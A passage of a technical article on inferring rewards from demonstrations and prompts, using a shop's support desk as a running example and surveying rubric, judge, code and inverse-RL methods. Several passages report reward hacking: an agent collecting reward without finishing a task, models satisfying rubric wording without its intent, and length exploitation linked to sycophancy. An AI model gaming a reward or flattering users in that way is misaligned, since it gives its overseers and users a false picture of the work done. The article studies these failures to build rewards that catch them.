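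A small set of features therefore reduces ambiguity by assuming that those features can express the shop's aim. The demonstrations can test this assumption only in part. If the discriminator can't separate demonstrations from replies that the shop's agents would plainly reject, the features are missing something. Even if it can separate them, the features may have captured a habit of the agents instead of their aim.

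The amount of data should influence the choice. PARED's smallest experiment used 500 demonstrations, and VARL's used 15,000 or more. A shop with 20 sample replies has far less data than any of these methods used. It could fit weights for perhaps two or three features, and would have to choose those features itself.

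## Searching for a reward written as instructions, a rubric or code

The simplest way to turn the shop's prompt into a reward is to rewrite it as a grading instruction. "Answer briefly and politely, and cite our policy" becomes "Score this reply from 1 to 10 for brevity, politeness and use of the shop's policy". A language model scores each reply using this instruction, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. It needs no training and no access to probabilities, and anyone can read the instruction.

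This often works when the prompt names the quality the shop wants and the judge can recognise it. It goes wrong when the prompt's wording was only a means to an end. A judge that took the manager's "use at most 40 words" literally would mark down the 80-word replies the manager wanted.

A plain description of the goal can make a poor grading instruction. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) gave a model that processes video the standard description of a robot task and asked it whether the robot had succeeded. When the task was to pick up a can and put it in place, the model reported success in 26.1% of the clips where the robot had not finished. On another task, fitting a nut, an agent trained on such scores collected more and more reward without ever fitting the nut.

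A prompt made up only of examples contains no instructions to rewrite for grading. The developer could paste the sample replies into the grading instruction and ask the judge how closely a new reply resembles them. But the judge would then have to infer which similarities matter, and nobody could read the criteria it used.

### Guessing the instruction from the reply

Small models make poor judges. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with up to 8 billion parameters on picking the best of four replies. On average, the models were right 17.3% of the time when they scored each reply separately and 21.0% when they ranked all four together, compared with 25% for random guessing.

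Their alternative, FLIP, shows the model only the reply and asks for the instruction that most plausibly produced it. The reward is the word overlap between this guess and the real instruction. Given a concise definition in reply to "what is soil degradation?", the model guessed "Define 'soil degradation'". Two of the guess's three words appear in the question, and two of the question's four words appear in the guess. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of 2/3 and 2/4, is 0.57. Given a longer answer that also covered causes, the model guessed "Explain soil degradation, and its causes", which scores only 0.4. The answer that kept to the question therefore received the higher reward.

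With FLIP, the same 13 models averaged 34.5%. Most of the gain came from spotting off-topic replies, where accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 27.3% for the best judging method. Accuracy on following precise instructions was 23.3%, still below chance. Counting shared words is also a crude way to score the guessed question. In another example, a question asks for the area of a circle and the answer gives a length in centimetres, so the model guesses a question about the perimeter. The guess exposes the error, but the two questions share nine of their ten words, so the reward is still 0.9.

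For a system prompt, the model predicts the prompt from the customer's question and the reply. Like the log-ratio reward, this favours replies that reveal the prompt, such as one that opens with "In line with our policy of short, polite answers". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that copying the instruction into a reply can raise its score, but FLIP remained more accurate than judging when they added paraphrased instructions to bad replies.

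A shop that has only sample replies cannot use FLIP as a reward, because it has no real instruction to compare with the one guessed from a reply. It can still ask a model what instruction might have produced the samples, and test the answers as candidates.

### One round of the search

A search for a written reward usually goes like this:

1. Show a language model some demonstrations next to other outputs, and ask for written rewards that would explain the difference.
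2. Score the outputs with each candidate, and count how often a demonstration beats the output next to it.
3. Keep the best candidates, show the model the cases they get wrong, and ask for revisions.
4. Repeat, then check the winner on demonstrations that played no part in the search.

The written reward may be one instruction, a program or a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual formula for a rubric with K criteria:

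r(x,y) = w₁ s(c₁,x,y) + w₂ s(c₂,x,y) + … + w_K s(c_K,x,y)

Here c₁ is the first criterion, w₁ is its weight, and s(c₁,x,y) is the score that a judge or a program gives the reply on that criterion. Some criteria, such as courtesy, apply to every customer. Others, such as whether the reply says if an opened kettle can be returned, apply to a single question.

Suppose the developer has four replies by the shop's agents and the model's replies to the same customers. The language model proposes three rubrics, in which each criterion scores 0 or 1 and has a weight of 1. Each of the last three columns gives the agent's score and then the model's.

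| Customer's problem | Agent's reply | Model's reply | Brevity and courtesy | Courtesy and policy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened kettle | Short, courteous, cites policy | Long, courteous | 2–1 | 2–1 | 3–1 |
| Late parcel | Short, courteous, cites policy | Long, courteous | 2–1 | 2–1 | 3–1 |
| Sale item | Short, courteous, cites policy | Short, courteous | 2–2 | 2–1 | 3–2 |
| Kettle gives shocks | Long, courteous, says to unplug it | Short, courteous | 1–2 | 1–1 | 1–2 |

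The rubric for courtesy and policy does best, ranking three pairs correctly and tying on one. The developer shows the tied pair to the language model, which suggests adding a criterion that the reply explains how to stay safe if a product could hurt someone. With a weight of 2 on this criterion, the agent's reply about the dangerous kettle beats the other reply 3 to 1, and the rubric ranks every pair correctly.

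Adding the same criterion to the rubric with all three qualities also gives a perfect result, since the last pair's scores become 3 to 2. When two replies differ only in length, one revised rubric scores them equally and the other scores the shorter one higher. The four pairs contain no evidence for either way of scoring length.

### Rewards in words

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, search for written principles that explain a set of preferences between pairs of responses. A developer with demonstrations can use their method by treating each demonstration as preferred to the model's own reply. They call a list of principles a constitution, and look for

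c* = argmax over c of agreement( p_o , p_M(c) ), with at most n principles in c

where p_o is the set of original choices and p_M(c) is the set of choices that a language model M makes when it follows the constitution c.

The algorithm first has a model propose principles for each pair separately, such as "select the more polite output". It then groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model applies every remaining principle to every pair, voting for one response or marking the principle as irrelevant. Finally, the algorithm drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or get more incorrect votes than correct ones, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top n.

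A judge model can agree with human labels because of its own preferences rather than the principles it is given. On ordinary human preferences, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without the principles as with them, so its agreement is weak evidence that the principles are right. Findeis and colleagues also reversed every label, which is a better test because the judge's usual preferences no longer help it match the labels. With principles recovered from 65 reversed pairs, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs, compared with 27% without them. In a larger test with 324 pairs, it matched 61% with the principles and 34% without them.

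Given the same principles, GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance on the reversed labels. A written reward therefore consists of both the text and the model that interprets it. If the shop moves its rubric to a new judge, it may get a different reward even if the text stays the same.

Demo2Reward, the method of Gumbsch and colleagues, searches for a better grading instruction instead of a list of principles. It needs only a few demonstrations, three in most of the experiments. Each one yields many clips, because the method cuts the video at every time step and labels each clip by whether the robot had finished by then. A second model sees a demonstration, the current instruction and some of the judge's mistakes, and writes a new instruction. The search keeps the new version if it raises

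(share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips that it accepts)

After 100 steps on the can task, the rate of false successes had fallen from 26.1% to zero, but the judge recognised only 68.8% of true successes, down from 100%. The objective rose from 0.749 to 1.007. An instruction that made the judge reject everything would have scored almost as high, at 1, so Gumbsch and colleagues run the search ten times and keep the best result. They weight false successes so heavily because an agent in training learns to exploit them. With the revised instruction, a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot about as reliably as it did with a hand-written test for success.

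Unfinished demonstrations are an easy source of bad examples for a robot task. They would be less useful for the support desk, because a search given half-written replies would mainly find rewards that check whether a reply is complete.

The criteria can instead come from actual mistakes. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) gave a language model wrong solutions to technical problems, with the right answers where available, and asked it what had gone wrong. This produced checklists of about 250 mistakes per subject. Each entry has a short description, a keyword and details of how to verify the mistake. To score a new solution, a judge picks the relevant keywords, then checks only the entries under them. The reward is 1 if no mistake applies and 0 otherwise.

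A model with 4 billion parameters was trained using a checklist drawn from 200 wrong solutions. The table shows the model's accuracy on competition mathematics.

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None with a reward | 5.5% |
| Judge without a checklist | 10.5% |
| Judge with the checklist | 15.2% |
| Automatic check against the right answers | 16.1% |

These are the best scores at any point during training, so they overstate how well all three rewards performed. On programming problems, the checklist raised the share of patches that ran without an error from 2.5% to 20%, but only 2.5% of patches fixed the problem. The checklist helps the judge catch wrong solutions, but it also makes the judge reject some correct ones, because a solution can include a mistake and still reach the right answer. The support desk could make a similar list from replies that led to complaints, though a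 reply can avoid every mistake on the list and still be curt.

### Rewards in code

In *GRACE*, Sapora and colleagues search over programs. A language model reads some of the expert's behaviour and writes functions that assign a number to a situation. The search scores each program on how well it separates the expert's situations from a random agent's, using the same kind of loss as a discriminator. It then picks promising programs, shows the model their code and the situations they scored wrongly, and asks for corrections. On simulated robots, it also trains an agent on the best program and adds that agent's behaviour to the non-expert examples, similar to refitting a discriminator.

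The table gives success rates in a grid world for agents trained on three rewards. GAIL is the adversarial method of Ho and Ermon.

| Task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations per task | *GRACE*, 8 demonstrations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open the matching door | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Many tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

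The comparison with GAIL slightly favours the programs, because they could read the type and colour of each object directly, while GAIL's discriminator had to work from pictures. Comparing the programs with the true reward is more informative. The programs separated expert from random behaviour perfectly on every task in the grid world, yet an agent trained on the program for the matching door succeeded less than half as often as one trained on the true reward. A reward can therefore rank all the available examples correctly and still be a poor guide to what an agent should do next. On the task with two doors, Sapora and colleagues fixed a similar problem by asking the model to rewrite the program so that the reward rose steadily along the expert's route.

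Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, use even less evidence, a description of the task and one expert recording. They also have a collection of other recordings of unknown quality, and they make 10,000 copies of the expert's recording with random noise. A candidate program earns a dominance score:

S = ½ × (share of other recordings that score no higher than the expert's) + ½ × (share of noisy copies that score lower)

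with a small margin of tolerance. A language model compares the best and worst programs, explains why one is better and revises the best. On nine datasets of simulated walking and running, agents that trained on the resulting rewards scored 724.8 in total. Agents scored 713.3 when the reward measured closeness to the expert's recording, and 692.4 with the benchmark's own reward. A program that beats the benchmark's own reward is a good training signal, but this is no sign that it matches what the benchmark's designers had in mind.

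One round of revision worked best for walking and running, and two worked best for mazes. The search always keeps the program with the highest dominance score, so extra rounds cannot lower that score, but they did lower the agents' performance. With a single demonstration, improving the fit soon yields no new information.

Code suits rewards that depend on a few measurable quantities. A program can count the words in a support reply or look for a link to the returns policy, but to score courtesy it would have to call a language model with a written grading instruction. Sapora and colleagues found that their method struggled with a simulated humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers, and they expect neural networks to handle images better than code does.

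### What decides between rewards that fit equally well

*GRACE* needs only eight demonstrations because the language model already has a strong prior about what a task is likely to involve. This prior also determines which candidates the search considers, and so which of the many rewards that fit the data the search can return. *Masked IRL* (2025) deliberately uses a language model's prior to identify, from a demonstration and an instruction, which parts of the situation matter. Training then makes the reward ignore the rest.

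*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the model's expectations and the evidence each contribute. GPT-4 wrote six reward programs for a simulated robot, and an agent trained on each. A person watched videos of the results and picked the best and worst, and GPT-4 wrote six more programs with these two choices in its context. Five rounds took 49 comparisons. Most of the experiments used a known score instead of a person. The table gives the best result of five runs.

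| Source of the reward | Four-legged robot | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|
| Best network trained on 49 comparisons | 5.99 | 0.26 |
| Best network trained on 15,000 comparisons | 8.54 | 0.32 |
| Best of 30 programs written without feedback | 9.35 | 9.48 |
| Programs revised after 49 comparisons | 12.04 | 13.23 |

Without any feedback, GPT-4's programs beat networks trained on 15,000 comparisons. Feedback improved the programs further, so the model did learn from the preferences, but more than half of the programs' final lead over the networks trained on 49 comparisons was there before any feedback. On a task with a cabinet, feedback made no difference.

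These expectations help when the shop is typical. A language model would probably dismiss the agents' initials at the end of each reply as a habit, which is usually right. But if this shop wants customers to be able to ask for the same agent again, the initials are part of the aim, and the model's expectations would cause it to miss that.

The other influence is a preference for short descriptions, which Findeis and colleagues impose by limiting the number of principles. Of the two perfect rubrics for the support desk, such a limit favours the one that omits brevity, because it has one fewer criterion. The limit protects against rubrics that fit accidents of the examples, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that it can't determine which aim the shop really has. Its effect also depends on how much a single phrase can cover. "Sounds like our best agents" is shorter than either rubric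 and may rank all four pairs correctly, but only because it leaves every decision to the judge.

More seriously, dropping principles relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs can remove important ones. If only one customer in a hundred writes about a dangerous product, the search would discard the safety criterion, however well it explained those cases. A developer who uses such a filter should review the discarded principles by hand.

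### Reading and editing the result

A written reward lets the shop use knowledge that isn't in the data. The manager can read the rubric, notice that it leaves out brevity, and add it in a minute. With a reward network, the developer would have to collect new examples and retrain it. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a network may still be more accurate with enough data.

However, the text may not describe what the judge responds to. Some of the instructions that Demo2Reward found were false. One called a blue stick red, apparently because of how the stick beside the robot's gripper looked to the model, and the instruction worked better with the wrong colour. Different runs also found different instructions that trained robots about equally well, so an instruction that works is only one of several possible explanations. To find out whether a criterion matters, a developer can delete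 it, score the replies again and see which rankings change.

The words can also be too vague to specify a reward. Shan and Shao cite work in which judges' scores for broad qualities such as helpfulness agreed only moderately with people's, even when the rubric described each level of quality. They also warn that a criterion's meaning can shift during training as the replies change, and that a model can learn to satisfy the wording without doing what the criterion intends.

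Some aims are never put into words. Yu, Tan and colleagues asked for a simulated humanoid to jump like a real human. In the most common result, the humanoid lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which got it off the ground. A volunteer gave feedback only by picking videos, without having to explain what makes a jump look human. The volunteer chose one in which the humanoid seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but stayed on the floor. After several more rounds of such choices, the humanoid bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping. Of 20 other people, 17 preferred this jump to the best one from programs written without feedback.

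## Finding evidence that separates the remaining candidates

A single long reply that the manager likes would be a strong hint that brevity is not essential. Even a hundred more sample replies that are all short, polite and cite policy would not show which of these qualities the shop wants.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity, such as the scale of the scores or a constant added to all of them, remains no matter how much behaviour an observer sees. Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some situations, but the observer has seen only situations where they lead to the same behaviour. The shop's samples leave experimental ambiguity, which the right evidence can remove.

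### What a model does when two rules fit

A prompted model has to write something even when the examples leave the aim open, and the rule it happens to follow shapes any reward computed from its behaviour. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models 16 labelled examples that two rules explained equally well. In one prompt, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment or for topic. They then tested the models on texts to which the two rules gave different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

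The models were much more likely to use sentiment than topic, length or punctuation. On tasks that compare two texts, the original GPT-3 tended to rely on superficial features such as shared words, while a version trained to follow instructions relied on meaning. Si and colleagues then tried to make both models follow the less usual rule. The table shows how often the models did so, averaged over several tasks.

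| Change to the prompt | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-trained GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful words as labels, instead of 0 and 1 | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction that names the rule | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| An explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half the examples replaced with ones that only the intended rule fits | 65.5% | 51.6% |

After the replacement in the last row, only one of the two rules fitted the whole prompt, but the instruction-trained model followed the other rule almost half the time. Length rules were especially hard to teach. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, this model's use of a length rule rose from 27.3% to only 40.1% with the replacement and 34.1% with an instruction.

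Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) had found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that models learned even less from the pairing of inputs and labels. When they gave the examples random labels, performance dropped by no more than five points for nearly all of the 12 models. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text lowered performance by 3 to 16 points for most of the models they tried. The models seemed to use the examples mainly to learn what kind of text to expect, which labels were possible and how to format an answer. If a model treated the shop's samples this way, a log-ratio reward would reflect their style but not the connection between a customer's question and the agent's answer.

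Later evidence is mixed. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) reviews studies in which random labels did little harm and others in which models learned new mappings from examples and lost accuracy when the input-label pairs were corrupted. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reversed the labels and found that small models are still hard to sway with examples that contradict what they would otherwise predict. The type of task also matters. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), shuffling the labels had little effect when models sorted audio clips into two or four categories, but it made speech transcription worse. Customer service replies are open-ended, like transcription, so Min and colleagues' result is probably a poor guide to them.

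*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports the closest recent counterpart to Si and colleagues' test. It compares examples that several rules could explain with examples that point to one rule. Two Qwen models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, were more accurate when the examples pointed to one rule, and the gap generally grew with more examples. Current models can evidently use such evidence, at least on simple tasks with one-phrase answers.

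### Examples that break the correlation

The easiest remedy is to search the shop's files for replies that have some of the qualities but not others. Three yes-or-no qualities make eight combinations, and the samples cover only one. An approved reply that is long, polite and cites policy is evidence against brevity as the aim, and an approved reply that is curt and cites policy is evidence against politeness. Real replies are better than invented ones, because *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) found that a correct example can make a model worse if its input is written differently from the questions the model will face.

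The file may already contain a few such replies, but a reward trained on all of it will learn mostly from the many easy cases. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gives the hard cases more weight, using failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning. It pairs outputs from a model trained to avoid toxic language with outputs from before that training. One part of the reward learns from every pair. The other learns only from pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and training pushes it to separate these pairs more sharply. In the version that needs no labels, the share of pairs treated as failures falls from 20% to zero during training.

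When Patel and colleagues retrained models with these rewards, the models produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and 4% for the true reward. The next table compares the rewards themselves. AUC measures how well a reward separates toxic from non-toxic text. The distance measures how much a reward's scores differ from the true reward's scores after removing differences in shift and scale, and ranges from 0 for identical scores to 2 for opposite ones.

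| Method | AUC | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximum-entropy method | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on failures found with true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight on failures found without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version without labels, which is the one a shop could use, classifies text best but is furthest from the true reward. Patel and colleagues write that it comes closest, but their own figures contradict this. They also prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit the data, but any additional constraint does that, even a wrong one. If the manager considers two replies equally good, a method that requires a clear winner will infer a preference that doesn't exist. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method may treat real ambiguity as error, which could explain the larger distance.

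### Adding a sentence of instruction

The manager could also add a sentence about what the samples are meant to show. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures the value of such a sentence as the number of extra examples a model would need to do equally well without it. In the experiments, models saw a few numbers with a standard deviation of 60 around an unknown mean and had to predict the next one. An added sentence gave an estimate of the mean with a standard deviation of 10. Precision is the inverse of the variance, so this sentence is as precise as (60/10)², or 36, examples. By the paper's measure, it would be equivalent to 34.6 examples for an ideal reasoner.

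None of the five models tested without reasoning got even a third of that value. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B got all of it. The log-ratio reward may therefore give too little weight to the most precise instructions in a prompt, because a developer usually reads a model's probabilities for a finished reply without letting the model reason first.

An instruction is worth much less if it could be wrong. When the prompt gave the sentence a 10% chance of being wrong, its value to an ideal reasoner fell from 34.6 examples to 5.0, and most of the remaining value came from checking the sentence against the numbers. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the ideal reasoner when they used reasoning, but without it they gained the value of only about one example. A line such as "apologise for the late delivery", which may have been meant for a single week of delays, therefore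 needs recent sample replies beside it.

Incomplete instructions also become more useful when combined with examples. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the value of a precise description that covers three of a task's five unknowns. On its own, the description is worth 3.2 examples, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the two unknowns it leaves out. Once 100 examples have narrowed those down, adding the description helps as much as adding another 44 examples. "Keep it short" is similarly incomplete, since courtesy and policy still have to be inferred from the samples.

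*Masked IRL* divides the work between the two sources in this way. A robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks which of these numbers matter. Training then fits the demonstrations while keeping the reward steady when the other numbers change:

loss = (misfit to the demonstrations) + λ · (change in reward when irrelevant numbers are perturbed)

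The demonstrations still have to supply the direction and strength of each preference. A method that only fed the instruction to the reward network needed, on average, 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero worked poorly when the language model chose which ones were irrelevant, probably because the demonstrations can outweigh a mistaken penalty but can't restore a deleted number. The support desk could apply the same penalty by changing the agents' initials in a reply and training the reward to give both versions the same score.

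When an instruction was vague, such as "Stay away" with no object, the language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person meant. Its suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. *Masked IRL* allowed it to list several readings, but it gave only 1.12 on average, so it usually gave a single reading even though it was wrong about a quarter of the time. The rewards were also trained on the most accurate of five rounds of guesses. The tests were easy too, because only one object mattered in each. There would be more ways to misread a shop that cares about two or three qualities at once.

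### Watching the same author in other situations

The shop's agents might write short replies because they value brevity or because the old contact form allowed only 300 characters. Their emails, which have no length limit, would help show which reason is correct. Amin and Singh generalise this idea to an observer who can choose the environments in which an agent acts.

An observer who can set up any environment over a fixed set of outcomes needs very few environments. Suppose the shop's best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0, and the observer wants to know how much the agent values settling a complaint with store credit. The agent chooses between store credit for certain and a gamble with even odds of the best and worst outcomes. An agent who takes the store credit must value it at 0.5 or more, so the next gamble offers a 75% chance of the best outcome. Each choice halves the range of possible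 values, so ten choices fix the value to within a thousandth. A single environment can test many outcomes at once, so the number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of outcomes and ε the permitted error.

A shop may have email, telephone and text-message support, and busy and quiet seasons, but it can't offer its agents arbitrary gambles. Amin and Singh show that, for a fixed list of environments like these, choosing at each step the environment expected to reveal the most about the reward function is within logarithmic factors of the best possible strategy.

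The scale, the constant and the possibility that the agent is indifferent to everything remain unresolved. These results also assume an agent that always acts optimally. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that sufficiently different environments identify the reward up to a constant when the agent also values variety in its actions, an assumption closer to KL-regularised training. None of these results separates what an author wants from the mistakes they make, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains.

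Collecting varied behaviour can take a lot of the author's time. Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a system that acts on a person's behalf, where the person demonstrates the right behaviour only when one of the system's choices surprises them. With such a system, the manager would rewrite only the replies that looked wrong. Each correction is likely to be informative because it covers a case where the current reward has failed.

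### Choosing a question

Asking the manager directly takes more of their time per answer, but the developer can aim each question at whatever is still unclear. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) extends inverse reward design from a single written reward to a series of questions. In its example, Alice adjusts a reward for a flight-booking program until the program picks the flight she wants, a $7 nonstop. She never mentions overnight flights, because the program never wrongly picked one. The method then asks her to choose between two rewards, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but her choice of the $8 one shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

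For the support desk, suppose that the shop cares about exactly one of brevity, politeness and policy citation, each equally likely. A good question has an answer that the developer cannot predict now but could predict if they knew the shop's aim. Mindermann and colleagues measure this as

information = H(answer) − average over candidates of H(answer, given the candidate)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The table applies the formula to three questions, each asking the manager to choose between two replies.

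| First reply | Second reply | Uncertainty about the answer | Average uncertainty if the aim were known | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only short | Polite and cites policy | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 bits |
| Only short | Only polite | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 bits |
| Short, polite and cites policy | None of these | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

In the first question, the manager picks the short reply only if the aim is brevity, which has a probability of one third. The answer has an entropy of 0.92 bits, all of it information about the aim, because someone who knew the aim could predict the answer with certainty. In the second question, each answer has a probability of one half, so the entropy is higher, at one bit. But a manager who cares only about policy, which also has a probability of one third, is indifferent and might as well toss a coin. That randomness accounts for a third of a bit, so the answer gives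 only 0.67 bits of information about the aim. A developer who asked the question with the least predictable answer would therefore choose the second, although the first is more informative. The third question is useless because every candidate gives the same answer, which is also why more samples like the shop's would not help.

If the manager picks the polite reply that cites policy, comparing a reply that is only polite with one that only cites policy will separate the remaining candidates. Starting with the better question therefore takes 1.67 questions on average, while starting with the other always takes two. These figures assume that the manager never makes a mistake. If the manager chooses the better reply only 88% of the time, the information from the two questions falls to 0.42 and 0.31 bits, but the better question is still more informative.

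If the manager can also answer "I don't mind", the order of the two questions reverses. Asking the manager to compare the short reply with the polite one then yields 1.58 bits, which is enough to identify the aim in one step because each candidate leads to a different answer. The other question still yields 0.92 bits.

Mindermann and colleagues tested their method with simulated users on two tasks, choosing flights and navigating a grid. Asking a series of small questions, even only five random ones, led to better choices in new situations than asking once for the best of all possible rewards. Choosing the questions by the formula improved the results further. The simulated users made errors at exactly the rate the method assumed, which real users would not do.

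In another test, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but every candidate reward scored each feature separately and added up the scores. The method reached high confidence and still made bad choices. The support desk would have the same problem if no candidate reward could include an exception for customers in danger. The method also can't learn the value of a feature that never occurs in the situations its questions cover, so at least one question has to involve a dangerous kettle.

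### Measuring what is still undecided

The developer needs an estimate of the remaining uncertainty to choose questions well or to know when to stop asking. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) keeps a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single best guess. Each reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in a language model's representation of a text. The distribution over the weights starts wide and narrows with each batch of pairs, and the distribution after one batch becomes the starting point for the next. Each pair again consists of an output from a model trained to avoid toxicity and one from its original version.

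Bou and colleagues measure the width of the distribution over the weights by the log-determinant of its covariance, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. With Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, it was −196 after a single round of fitting and −897 after five sequential rounds. The reward picked the less toxic text in about 76% of pairs after the single round and 75% after the five, so accuracy alone did not reveal any improvement. But when they trained the model on the reward from the first of the five rounds, it avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

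The fall of 701 in the log-determinant is modest. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers, so the variance of a typical weight fell by about 29%. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the data arrive in five batches or all at once, so if the single round used the same pairs, the extra narrowing came from the approximation and not from the evidence.

The width of the distribution can help flag inputs on which the reward is unreliable. When Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, the variance of the reward identified the affected outputs with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for the average reward and little better than chance for a toxicity classifier. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data. This is less impressive because, when the reward is a weighted sum of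 features, both quantities grow as a text's features move away from their average.

A narrow distribution over the weights can be misleading when the examples are all alike. Suppose that in every pair the preferred reply is shorter, politer and more explicit about policy than the rejected one. The pairs then provide information about the sum of the three weights but not about how it divides among them. If each weight starts with a variance of 1 and the pairs measure the sum with a variance of 0.01, the variance of the difference between the weights for brevity and politeness remains 2. *The Alignment Auditor* uses an approximation that gives each weight its own variance and does not record how the weights depend on one another. Such an approximation would wrongly put the variance of the difference at about 0.02.

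Tracking how 2,048 weights depend on one another takes about two million numbers, but for three named qualities it takes only six. A shop that scores its replies on a few named qualities can therefore do the full calculation. It would show that the evidence so far doesn't separate the effect of brevity from that of politeness, so the manager should compare a reply that is only short with one that is only polite.

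## Testing the recovered reward and training on it

Once the manager has answered a few such questions, the developer has a reward that fits all the evidence so far. It may still be wrong, and a model trained on it may find ways to score well that nobody intended. Several tests can catch a bad reward before the model reaches customers, and it makes sense to start with the ones that take the least effort.

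### Ranking replies that the reward has not seen

Before fitting the reward, the developer sets aside some of the agents' replies. After fitting it, they check whether the reward scores each of these replies above the model's own reply to the same customer. If it doesn't, the reward has not captured the difference between the agents' replies and the model's.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. With 20 pairs, a reward that is right only 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of a perfect score. The test replies also share any incidental features of the replies used for fitting. If all the agents sign off with their initials, a reward that favors initials will pass easily. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) add in *STARC* that such a test only covers text like the text in the test set, and training moves the model's output away from that text.

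### Changing one quality at a time

The developer can find out whether the reward responds to courtesy or to initials by editing a reply so that only one of them changes, then scoring both versions. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) includes a prompt for making such edits. The prompt instructs a language model to find the parts of a response that affect a given quality, change only those, and check that everything else is the same.

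Suppose the developer has a language model edit 50 approved replies in several ways and gets these average changes in score:

| Edit | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Reworded, with every quality kept | −0.2 |
| Courteous phrases removed | −0.9 |
| Citation of the returns policy removed | −0.8 |
| Return period changed from 30 days to 90 | −0.2 |
| Two sentences of padding added | −0.3 |
| Agent's initials added | +0.7 |
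| Safety advice removed (dangerous products only) | +0.4 |

In the first row, a control, rewording alone lowers the reward by 0.2 points, probably because the editing model's style differs from the agents', so the developer should add 0.2 to every other row. After this correction, courtesy adds 0.7 points and the citation adds 0.6. The wrong return period doesn't change the reward, so a reply gets credit for a citation even when the citation is incorrect. Padding lowers the reward by only 0.1, which is a problem if the manager wants brevity. Initials add 0.9, more than courtesy. Worst of all, a reply about a dangerous kettle gains 0.6 points when its safety advice is removed, perhaps because none of the samples contained any. The developer can remove the initials from the training data and ask the manager for a few replies about dangerous products.

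An edit can change more than intended. If shortening a reply also removes the return period, the test measures lost information as well as length. *DynaCF* (2026) therefore rejects edits that change too many original words, requires edits to keep every number in mathematics and code, and shortens a preferred response only when it is much longer than the rejected one. If no valid edit is left, it treats the response as free of shortcuts. For a test, it would be safer to record the response as untested.

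*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) sorts existing replies by length and compares the average reward in each group, which is quicker than editing replies. But longer replies may score higher because they contain more useful information, and Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that this explains part of the link between length and reward. Adding padding to one copy of a reply and useful details to another can separate the effect of length from the effect of information.

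The editing test finds only the shortcuts somebody thinks to check, but one failure can point to others. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which a model trained to exploit a reward's bias towards length also became more sycophantic, and the reverse happened too. If padding raises the score, the developer should next test whether flattery does.

### Comparing the reward with a known one

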